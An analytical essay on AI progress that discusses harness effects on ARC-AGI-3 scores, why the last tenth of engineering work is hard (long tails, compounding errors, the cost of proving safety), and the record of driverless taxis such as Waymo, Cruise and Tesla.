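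A language model plays through software called a harness, which shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead. When OpenAI turned on those two settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

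In September OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize tested it on games that are not public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model choose which notes to carry forward, and the other uses OpenAI's methods for preserving reasoning and summarising. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

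| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's context management. Even the lowest effort setting with OpenAI's context management beat the highest effort setting on the standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

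On this evidence, the last part of the score came from the software around the model. OpenAI did not write that software for puzzles. It uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, where customers are annoyed when the model loses track of a long job. This counts against the premise that only people aiming at general AI will complete the last part, since ordinary product work did so here. It doesn't refute the premise, because OpenAI is also aiming at general AI, and a score on one test is far from general AI.

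It's also debatable which harness best shows what Astra can do. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the standard harness arguably takes away part of the system. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness, where every model has the same minimal interface and must decide for itself what to write down. A model that could solve the games only with a particular harness would still be solving them, but we would want to know how much the harness contributed.

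The model made a large difference too. On the standard harness, the best score rose by 54.9 points from Sol to Astra, and OpenAI's context management then added another 37.2 points. The gain from context management depends on the model, because memory helps more when a model has worked out something worth remembering. Sol gained only 25 points from the same kind of settings, though on a different set of games.

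The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* mentions a bigger improvement, from a harness built by Nvidia that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. That may not be a perfect score, since the score also counts actions. This is a fairly clear example of part-by-part design, in which one company trained the model and another built the software that let it finish.

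Models have begun to do some of this work themselves. In a third setup, which let Astra run its own code, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. In the runs with OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

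High scores on the ARC tests are no longer simply by-products. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI published results on them in 2025. The main theme that year was software that repeatedly revises an attempt at a task in response to feedback, some of it built around commercial models. Once companies advertise a score, they have a reason to prepare for the test. The hidden games are new to the model, but the general format isn't, so a high score may partly reflect practice on similar games.

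### Whether general AI has arrived

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and according to The Next Web, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but is "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". As ARC Prize points out, the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

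The Next Web also corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still an enormous gain. The Next Web adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, gave Astra the same overall score as the model it replaced. Astra was better at long knowledge work and made fewer false statements, but did worse on a set of economically weighted tasks, banking support and scientific programming.

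Part of the dispute is about definitions. ARC Prize requires the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, also requires systems to be "highly autonomous". Three days after Astra's launch, *Research acceleration* reported that people still chose OpenAI's research priorities and judged the results. Its figures on human intervention run only to July, so they don't measure Astra as released, but they fit poorly with "autonomous". Under the definition used here, the games are evidence that Astra can handle at least one kind of task nobody prepared it for. It is still unknown whether Astra can do most of the intellectual tasks people can, and a set of puzzles isn't enough to determine that.

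People are arguing about which harness to count and how many kinds of work are enough for a system to be general. The dispute is some evidence that generality arrives unevenly and in pieces. If a narrow system had suddenly turned out to be general, people would be arguing about what to do with it.

### The route that fits the record

General ability is best described as a foreseen by-product. The developers trained on broad data because they expected broad skills, and often got them before they could say which ones. Some individual abilities, such as the jump in exploitation, were more of a surprise, though Anthropic and OpenAI had both been testing for security skills for some time. OpenAI also announced its research intern eleven months ahead and says that it arrived on schedule, which suggests that it was not an accident, although OpenAI both set the target and judged the result.

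A growing share of what recent systems can do was designed part by part. Developers now add memory, tools, simulated users and training on particular jobs to a model whose broad skills came from predicting text, and they know what they are trying to make. Voss and Jovanović might still say that hardly anyone is building general AI directly, because nobody designed those broad skills piece by piece.

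## Why the last part of an engineering task is often the hardest

In September 1985, the computer scientist Jon Bentley published *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, a magazine column containing dozens of sayings sent in by readers. One, from Tom Cargill of Bell Labs, was that writing nine-tenths of a program uses up 90 percent of the time, and writing the last tenth uses up another 90 percent. It appeared in the column as the "Rule of Credibility", but programmers now know it as the ninety-ninety rule.

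The rule is a joke about schedules and isn't based on measurements. Its percentages add up to 180, so taken literally, it means that a job planned for ten months takes eighteen, with nine of them spent on the last tenth of the code. Bentley told his readers to take every saying in the column with a grain of salt, since some contradicted others. The entry *Ninety-Ninety Rule* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, adds a similar maxim from Douglas Hartree, an early British computer scientist: the time left until a project is finished tends to become constant.

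### What the data on overruns show

In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) compared the costs and estimates of 5,392 computing projects that firms and US government agencies finished between 2002 and 2014. The average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, but the median was 1.0, and projects came in under budget about as often as over it. A small number of extreme overruns pulled up the average. In the worst, a small software customisation with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000.

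The large overruns followed a power law, so extreme cases are far more common than under a bell curve. On the curve that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted, about 12% of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate should cost more than ten times it. They suggest this happens because the parts of a computer system depend on each other, so a fault in one part forces changes in others, which force more changes. Their simulation of this process also produced large overruns. Such a chain reaction could start at any stage of a project, and comparing the estimate with the final cost doesn't show when the money was spent. Actual results are probably worse than those in their sample, because only 29 of the 367 firms they approached agreed to share data and the sample leaves out abandoned projects.

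Very large projects do worse. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Flyvbjerg reports that nine out of ten megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more, go over budget. The Sydney Opera House went over by 1,400 percent. But several of the causes he lists begin long before the end, including optimistic estimates, early commitment to one design and changes in what the project is supposed to deliver. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) likewise finds delays in different phases of a project and attributes low estimates to poor planning.

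So a late project doesn't prove that the last tenth caused the delay. If planners expect a job to take half as long as it really will, and the team works at a steady pace, the job will be only half done on its due date, but it will seem stuck near the end to everyone waiting for it.

### Doing the easy parts first

A better reason to expect the last part to be hard is that people tend to begin with what they know how to do. Suppose a job has ten parts, which take one week, two weeks and so on up to ten, and a team does them in that order. The last part is the hardest, but it takes only 10 of the 55 weeks, or 18%. For it to take half the total time, as in the joke, each part would have to take about twice as long as the one before. So doing the easy parts first ensures that the last part is the hardest, but not that it takes most of the time.

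Some teams do the hard part first. One saying in Bentley's column recommends this because, if the hard part turns out to be impossible, time spent on the rest is wasted. Another recommends starting with the easy part, because the part that seems easy often turns out to be the hard one.

The same sorting can distort measures of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra gave an example in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Programmers store code and report faults on GitHub, and one proposed measure is the share of open issues there that AI resolves instead of people. Once AI can handle a certain kind of issue, programmers will use it for all issues of that kind, leaving open only the ones it can't handle. The measure could then make AI look stuck while it was improving quickly.

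### Many situations, each of them rare

Driving, office work and conversation all have a long tail of kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. As a simple model, suppose there are a million kinds of situation, and the frequency of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth most common kind comes up a tenth as often as the most common.

On this scale, the frequencies of the *k* most common types add up to approximately ln *k* + 0.577, and the total for all million types is 14.39. To handle a share *s* of all encounters, a system must therefore handle the *k* most common types, where ln *k* + 0.577 = 14.39 × *s*.

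| Share of encounters handled | Types of situation needed | How often the rarest of these comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 750 | once in 11,000 encounters |
| 90% | about 237,000 | once in 3.4 million |
| 99% | about 866,000 | once in 12.5 million |

Fewer than a thousand types of event account for half of everything that happens, which is why a demonstration can look so good. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% means handling another 629,000 types, more than two and a half times as many as the first 90% required. A system that can learn only from experience also has to wait much longer to encounter each of these.

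The result depends heavily on how quickly the frequencies fall. If they are proportional to 1 divided by the square of the rank, 6 types cover 90% of encounters, 61 cover 99% and 608 cover 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in failures still takes about ten times as many types, but a small team could work through the list. Nobody has catalogued the situations that arise in intellectual work, so any choice of curve for general AI is a guess.

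### Small errors in long tasks

Errors compound over the steps of a long task. If a task has 100 steps and any error ruins it, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. The longest task that a system can complete half the time is about 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows tasks about ten times as long.

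This explains why a system that seems nearly finished when people test it one step at a time can be useless for a whole job. It doesn't show that the remaining errors are hard to remove. It also assumes that every error is fatal, which is rarely true for people because they notice many of their own mistakes. A system that errs on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten errors does as well as one that errs on 0.1% and fixes none.

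Narayanan described a gap between capability and reliability, where a system can do a task but can't be trusted to do it every time. Cotra thought the gap might come from one or two missing abilities, such as noticing one's own errors and learning from few examples. If AI systems matched humans at these, developers might not have to collect huge amounts of data to make each task more reliable. Narayanan still thought a long period of improvement was the most likely outcome, but agreed that it was "not logically required". As of April 2025, he had seen no sign that more computing power could make systems reliable without new ideas.

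### The cost of proof

Making a system safe and showing that it is safe are separate jobs, and the cost of the second grows as failures become rarer. Suppose a car has a probability *r* of a fatal failure on any given mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, testers need enough failure-free miles that a car with rate *r* would have had only a 5% chance of managing them. Setting (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

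*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 3/*r*.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. By the same method, a single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

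Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer. A test would need about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of detecting a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, and 215 billion miles if the rate were 5% lower. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. The same fleet could drive that far in two months.

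Kalra and Paddock thought 8.8 billion miles of driving were necessary to estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, asked why their calculation used only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, the fleet would cover that distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but the public would be riding in those 100,000 cars before anyone had proof that they were safe. Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what test-driving could establish before the cars went on sale, and concluded that developers would also need simulations, pilot studies and other methods.

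The work of proving that a general AI system is safe can delay its use, but it doesn't make the system harder to build. A laboratory could run one for years before anybody could show that it was safe to put in charge of a hospital.

### Failures that appear only in use

Some faults stay hidden however carefully developers test. Bentley tells of Vic Vyssotsky, a programmer who spent a week in the early 1960s speeding up part of a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. He introduced a fault that nobody noticed for two years, because more than 100,000 compilations ran without using that part. By the 3/*r* formula, that clean record would have justified confidence only that the fault affected fewer than about one compilation in 33,000.

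Users also do things that no developer thought to test. Brian Kernighan, another Bell Labs programmer quoted in the column, said that each new user of a new system uncovers a new class of bugs.

Narayanan thinks this limits the speed of AI development. He doesn't believe people will always have to program responses to unusual cases by hand, because a system can learn them, but he expects much of that learning to require real organisations doing real tasks. Developers then have to wait for the data, and the public may not want to serve as test subjects. The problem is worst where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan found AI tools that write research reports more useful than ones that shop on the web, partly because a bad paragraph does less harm than a bad purchase.

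Cotra asked whether training on games, code and simulations might transfer to such work. She imagined that after ten million attempts at video games, an AI might need only 10,000 real examples to learn to be a lawyer, instead of ten million. Narayanan agreed that this would count against his view, and said the most convincing evidence would be a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, developed mostly in a laboratory. The transfer experiments described earlier don't settle this, because planning a wedding has no set of correct answers to check against.

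### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress towards a dependable product is a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine. The second nine means 99%, the third means 99.9%, and in his view "every single nine is the same amount of work". He recalled taking a flawless ride in a driverless car around 2014 and thinking afterwards that the technology was very close.

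On this account, every stage is equally hard, but most of the work still comes after 90%. The table compares this account with two alternatives in which each nine takes more work than the last. The first nine takes one unit of work in every column.

| Success rate | Total work if every nine costs the same | Total if each costs twice the last | Total if each costs ten times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
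| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 7 | 111 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 15 | 1,111 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 31 | 11,111 |

If the goal is a 99.999% success rate, the work that remains at 90% is 80% of the total when each extra nine takes the same effort, and 97% when each takes twice as much as the one before. Someone looking only at the success rate would see a very hard last tenth in both cases, but the forecasts differ. If a team's latest nine took two years and the effort per nine is constant, it can expect the next in two more years. If the effort doubles each time and the team's resources stay the same, it should expect the next nine to take four years and the one after that eight.

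Karpathy offered his rule as a lesson from experience, and he was unsure whether his team had gained two nines or three in about five years at Tesla, so it would be unwise to treat the rule as precise. The long-tail model doesn't reproduce his rule. When frequencies fall with the square of the rank, each nine takes about ten times as many types as the last. When they fall with the rank itself, the first nine takes 237,000 types, the second 629,000 and the third only about 120,000, because the list of a million is running out, which a real list might never do. Even if Karpathy is right about engineering, each further nine takes ten times as many trials to demonstrate, since the number of trials needed is about 3/*r*.

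How many nines of reliability a system needs depends on its use. Karpathy said that the gap between demonstration and product is large where failure does serious harm, as in driving, and that many jobs don't carry that risk. He put serious software in the same class as driving, since one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel pointed out that a human driver makes a mistake about once in seven years, while an AI system that writes code constantly would do a comparable amount of work in much less time.

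### Ten percent of what?

The last-ten-percent argument depends on how progress is measured, which people who make it rarely specify. Cargill's saying is about lines of code, and Karpathy's nines are about success rates. In the long-tail model, a system that handles 90% of encounters handles only 24% of the types of situation, so it is nearly finished by one measure and far from finished by the other. If progress is measured by effort, the last tenth takes a tenth of the work by definition.

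Who chose the scale, and when, also matters. Anyone looking back at a project can usually find some measure that reached 90% early and then slowed down. The endpoint can move too. When Patel asked Karpathy why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy answered that it wasn't finished, because he meant self-driving at a scale where people no longer need a licence. That is a reasonable definition, but someone whose goal was a perfect ride across Palo Alto would say that engineers reached it by 2014. As long as the endpoint keeps moving away, Hartree's maxim about a constant time to completion will be true however hard or easy the last tenth is.

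A fair test would fix the scale and endpoint in advance, then record the effort spent on each part. This would be hard for general AI because its definition is still disputed. The definition used here may require less reliability than driving does, since people make many mistakes in intellectual work.

### Closing many rare cases at once

The calculation with a million types relies on the assumption that developers have to deal with each type separately. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a reason to doubt this. Sutton argued that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that built in human knowledge by a large margin. In chess, programs built around a human understanding of the game lost to programs that relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and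 the vocal tract. Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge helped at first, but later stopped helping and even got in the way. He concluded that the world is too complex for people to write down, so researchers should build only the methods by which a machine can learn about it.

Writing a separate fix for every odd situation on the road builds human knowledge into the system. In the long-tail model, a system that has mastered the 750 most common types of situation and fails at everything else handles half of all encounters. Suppose a better training method then lets it succeed in 90% of unfamiliar situations (an invented figure). It would handle 95% of encounters, even though nobody had worked on the other types. To reach 95% one type at a time, it would have to master about 487,000 types.

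Patel raised a related objection with Karpathy. He said much of the time spent on driverless cars went into basic perception and enough common sense to cope with something slightly unfamiliar, such as a person waving traffic down the road. Current AI models already have these abilities, he argued, so using them in a new field might be more like taking a finished driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much work these abilities would save. He agreed that newer models generalise better, but said they still make many mistakes and have many gaps to fill.

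Sutton's evidence doesn't cover the last few nines of reliability. A chess program only needs to beat its opponent, and a speech recogniser can be far better than its rivals while still getting a word wrong in every paragraph. His examples show that general methods raise overall performance, but not that they will remove the rare failures that remain. General methods also don't make it easier to prove that a system is reliable.

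### Whether anyone has to aim at the last part

Companies that sell narrow products have to work on reliability anyway, so they would work on most of these difficulties even if nobody were aiming at general AI.

Doing the easy parts first is the most likely exception. Companies may automate whatever sells and leave out abilities that no product needs. If general AI depends on one of those abilities, only people who want general AI for its own sake have a reason to work on it. The deliberate-effort view would then be right because the missing ability had no market, though it might not be difficult to develop.

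A long tail of rare situations may also lead a narrow project to build something more general. In the toy model of tasks and costs, a general mechanism became cheaper than separate solutions at 50 tasks. A company whose cars must handle hundreds of thousands of kinds of situation is far past that point. But the mechanism would only need to handle situations on the road, so it might not help with unrelated tasks such as tax law.

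If Narayanan is right that systems must learn from real use, companies with customers will do most of the last part of the work, whether or not they are aiming at general AI. Cotra thought it plausible that AI companies would put just enough effort into products to keep investors interested while training for a general system in simulations and on their own internal work. In that case, people aiming at general AI would complete the last part, and the public might see few of the earlier failures. Narayanan agreed that this was the companies' strategy, but thought they had been forced to put much more effort into products than they had hoped.

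## The record of driverless cars

Engineers demonstrated impressive self-driving cars many years before the public could ride in one, so people who argue that the last ten percent is hardest often use driving as their example. The record is also unusually detailed because American regulators require companies to report crashes and other failures.

### From desert races to taxis

In March 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself along a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got further than about seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. For the third race, in November 2007, DARPA used a former air base where the vehicles had to obey traffic laws and share the streets with human drivers. Six of the eleven finalists completed the 60-mile course.

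Google hired leading members of the winning teams and started its own project in 2009. Google's founders chose ten difficult 100-mile routes on Californian roads and asked the team to drive each one without the person in the driver's seat taking over. The team had completed all ten by autumn 2010. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode through Austin in a Google car with nobody else in it.

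The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. It launched a driverless taxi service for the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund.)

Waymo's main rival was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country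 and never restarted it. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in early 2026, a level Waymo reached by March. Weekly rides therefore grew about fivefold in the first year, fivefold again in the next eleven months and twofold in the eleven months after that.

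### Which part took longest

| Stage | Approximate length in years |
|---|---|
| From no finishers in the desert (2004) to five (2005) | 1.6 |
| From the desert to traffic on an air base (2007) | 2.1 |
| From the start of Google's project (2009) to the ten routes (2010) | under 2 |
| From the ten routes to a passenger riding alone (2015) | 5 |
| From that ride to a driverless public service (2020) | 5 |
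| From the public service to 50,000 paid rides a week (2024) | 3.6 |
| From 50,000 to 500,000 paid rides a week (2026) | 1.8 |

Google gave an impressive demonstration less than two years after starting its project, but took ten more years to open a public service. About 85% of the project's time before launch came after the demonstration. Spending was probably even more concentrated in the later years. Google spent about $1.1 billion from 2009 to 2015, according to court filings from a 2017 lawsuit, while Waymo raised $16 billion in a single funding round in February 2026. But much of the later money pays for cars and depots rather than engineering.

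Another way to measure progress is how often a test driver has to take over. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that the state publishes these incidents every year. Waymo's test drivers took over about once every 1,200 miles in the 2015 figures, once every 5,100 miles in 2016 and once every 30,000 miles in 2020. That is a gain of about 1.4 nines of reliability in five years. The first 0.6 of a nine took one year and the other 0.8 took four, so progress appears to have slowed, contrary to the rule that every nine takes the same work. But companies had some discretion over which incidents to report, and Waymo changed where it tested, so the figures are weak evidence about how much work each nine takes.

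The last part of the work therefore took by far the longest if the goal is a taxi service in one city, but it has barely begun if the goal is to replace human drivers. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), while Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At that rate, Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 16,000.

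The table also shows that progress did not keep slowing after Waymo opened a working service. Rides then grew tenfold in less time than any stage had taken since the ten routes. The last-ten-percent argument is about finishing a system, not about how fast a finished system spreads.

### The services at the end of 2026

Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas according to Potter (2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), or 13 according to Aguilar Prieto (2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It has more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles, and a safety recall in June covered nearly 3,900 across the country.

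Waymo aimed to reach one million paid rides a week by the end of the year. UA.News, citing a December TechCrunch report, still gives a figure of more than 500,000 from earlier in the year. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses more recent numbers from California's regulators. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, which was a record and 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% above the previous peak in April.

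Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and began to remove the employees in January 2026. Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026) reports that Tesla had counted 380,000 miles without human supervision by July. The count had passed 3.1 million by 18 October, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). In November, Texas's register of driverless cars included 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles, although Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) warns that a registered car may not be carrying passengers.

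About half of Tesla's registered cars in Texas are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an audit on 3 September, the day Tesla put the first Cybercabs into commercial service. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine how Tesla concluded that a car without those controls meets federal safety standards. Tesla has since extended Cybercab rides to Dallas and begun inviting a few customers to buy one for $29,990 plus $299 a month.

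Amazon's subsidiary Zoox opened a public service in Las Vegas in September 2025, also using a vehicle with no steering wheel. The largest operator in China is Baidu's Apollo Go. Baidu said it was giving more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025, the same number Waymo had given that April. Two smaller Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also run driverless taxis, and WeRide has expanded to the Gulf. Several companies have therefore gone from demonstration to service, with different designs and under different regulators.

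### How much safer Waymo's cars are

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent, with about 3 instead of the expected 58. These counts include every injury to anyone involved, regardless of who was at fault.

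Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies a great deal with the type of crash. Measured in nines of reliability, it is about three-quarters of a nine for all injury crashes and 1.3 nines for serious ones.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
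| Involving a single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

A careful driver can often avoid a collision at an intersection but has less control over being hit from behind. Auto Service World reports that in the IIHS study, Waymo's car struck the other vehicle in only about 14% of the crashes serious enough to report to the police.

Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA, including minor ones, and for this comparison it counts those in which someone was hurt. For human drivers, it uses police records and official mileage from the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes. Because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, it also raises the human rate to compensate. Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million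 miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. In a separate study of crashes from 2021 to 2024, IIHS researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

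The two analyses agree on injuries overall but differ widely on San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, its best result among the three cities where it has driven most. IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. The analyses differ partly because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries. Each city's percentage also depends on how often its human drivers crash. By Waymo's figures, its cars have similar injury-crash rates in Phoenix and San Francisco (0.56 and 0.67 per million miles), but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco (6.71, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix).

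Insurance claims provide another check, because they don't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general, and 90% less frequent than for people driving recent models with modern safety equipment. So the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

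None of these studies shows that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person, because the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. They also can't establish whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people, and the company says it hasn't driven far enough for a separate result on deaths. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive without a death, but people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of cars that included an empty Waymo.

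Tesla's record is too short to show whether its cars are more or less safe than Waymo's. Tesla reports no injuries in 3.1 million miles and estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. If that estimate is right, the record is good evidence that Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers. But at Waymo's injury rate, Tesla's cars would have had about two injury crashes on average, and a 12% chance of none.

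Researchers can't calculate a crash rate for companies that don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, so it can include every company. However, a company could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash too often.

### What the cars still get wrong

Waymo's crash figures cover only surface streets. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and has since had to stop twice. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways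 on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", and that Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere.

Waymo had already tried to solve this problem. It stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and in June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. It changed the software and gradually resumed the rides from the end of July. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents happened after those corrections. Waymo has since filed two more recalls, for closed freeway lanes and for intersections where a person directs traffic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*.

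Roadworks are common and engineers expect them, but every site has its own arrangement of cones, signs and workers, so a correction that handles a dozen known sites may fail at the next. Engineers can easily believe they have solved a familiar category like this when a long tail of unusual cases remains.

Other failures also involved temporary or unusual conditions. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars after several passed school buses stopped with red lights flashing. It paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were driving into flooded streets. Its cars also stopped working during a power cut in San Francisco. The five areas covered by Waymo's safety figures get hardly any snow, so the figures give no evidence about winter driving.

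Few of these failures appear in the injury statistics. Nobody was hurt in the November construction zone incident, and a car could pass many school buses illegally before hitting a child. This is why the DMV could judge Waymo unfit for the freeway even though it had 82% fewer injury crashes. The cars avoid collisions more reliably than people do, but they are apparently worse at recognising temporary changes to the rules of the road.

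When a Waymo car can't interpret a situation, it contacts a remote worker, who gives it more information, but the car still does the driving. In California this happened 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in that period, so at least 96% of them needed no help. By this measure of independence, Waymo has not reached its second nine, although it fails about once in 1.5 million miles if a failure means an injury.

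Hubbard also found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, or some of the empty miles may have been preparation for new areas. Human taxi drivers also travel without passengers, so this is mostly a problem of cost. Empty miles also increase the need for remote staff, because requests for help rise with total miles driven.

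### Two routes to a car without a driver

Zoox aimed at full autonomy from the start. Google considered selling driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person watches the road, before committing to cars that need no driver. Cruise also moved to driverless cars after starting with assistance. Its first product, announced in 2014, was a kit that let certain Audi cars drive themselves on highways while the driver paid attention. Other manufacturers kept to assistance, with products such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise. If autonomy could arise by accident from better assistance, one of these companies might have discovered that its product no longer needed the driver, but none has announced this.

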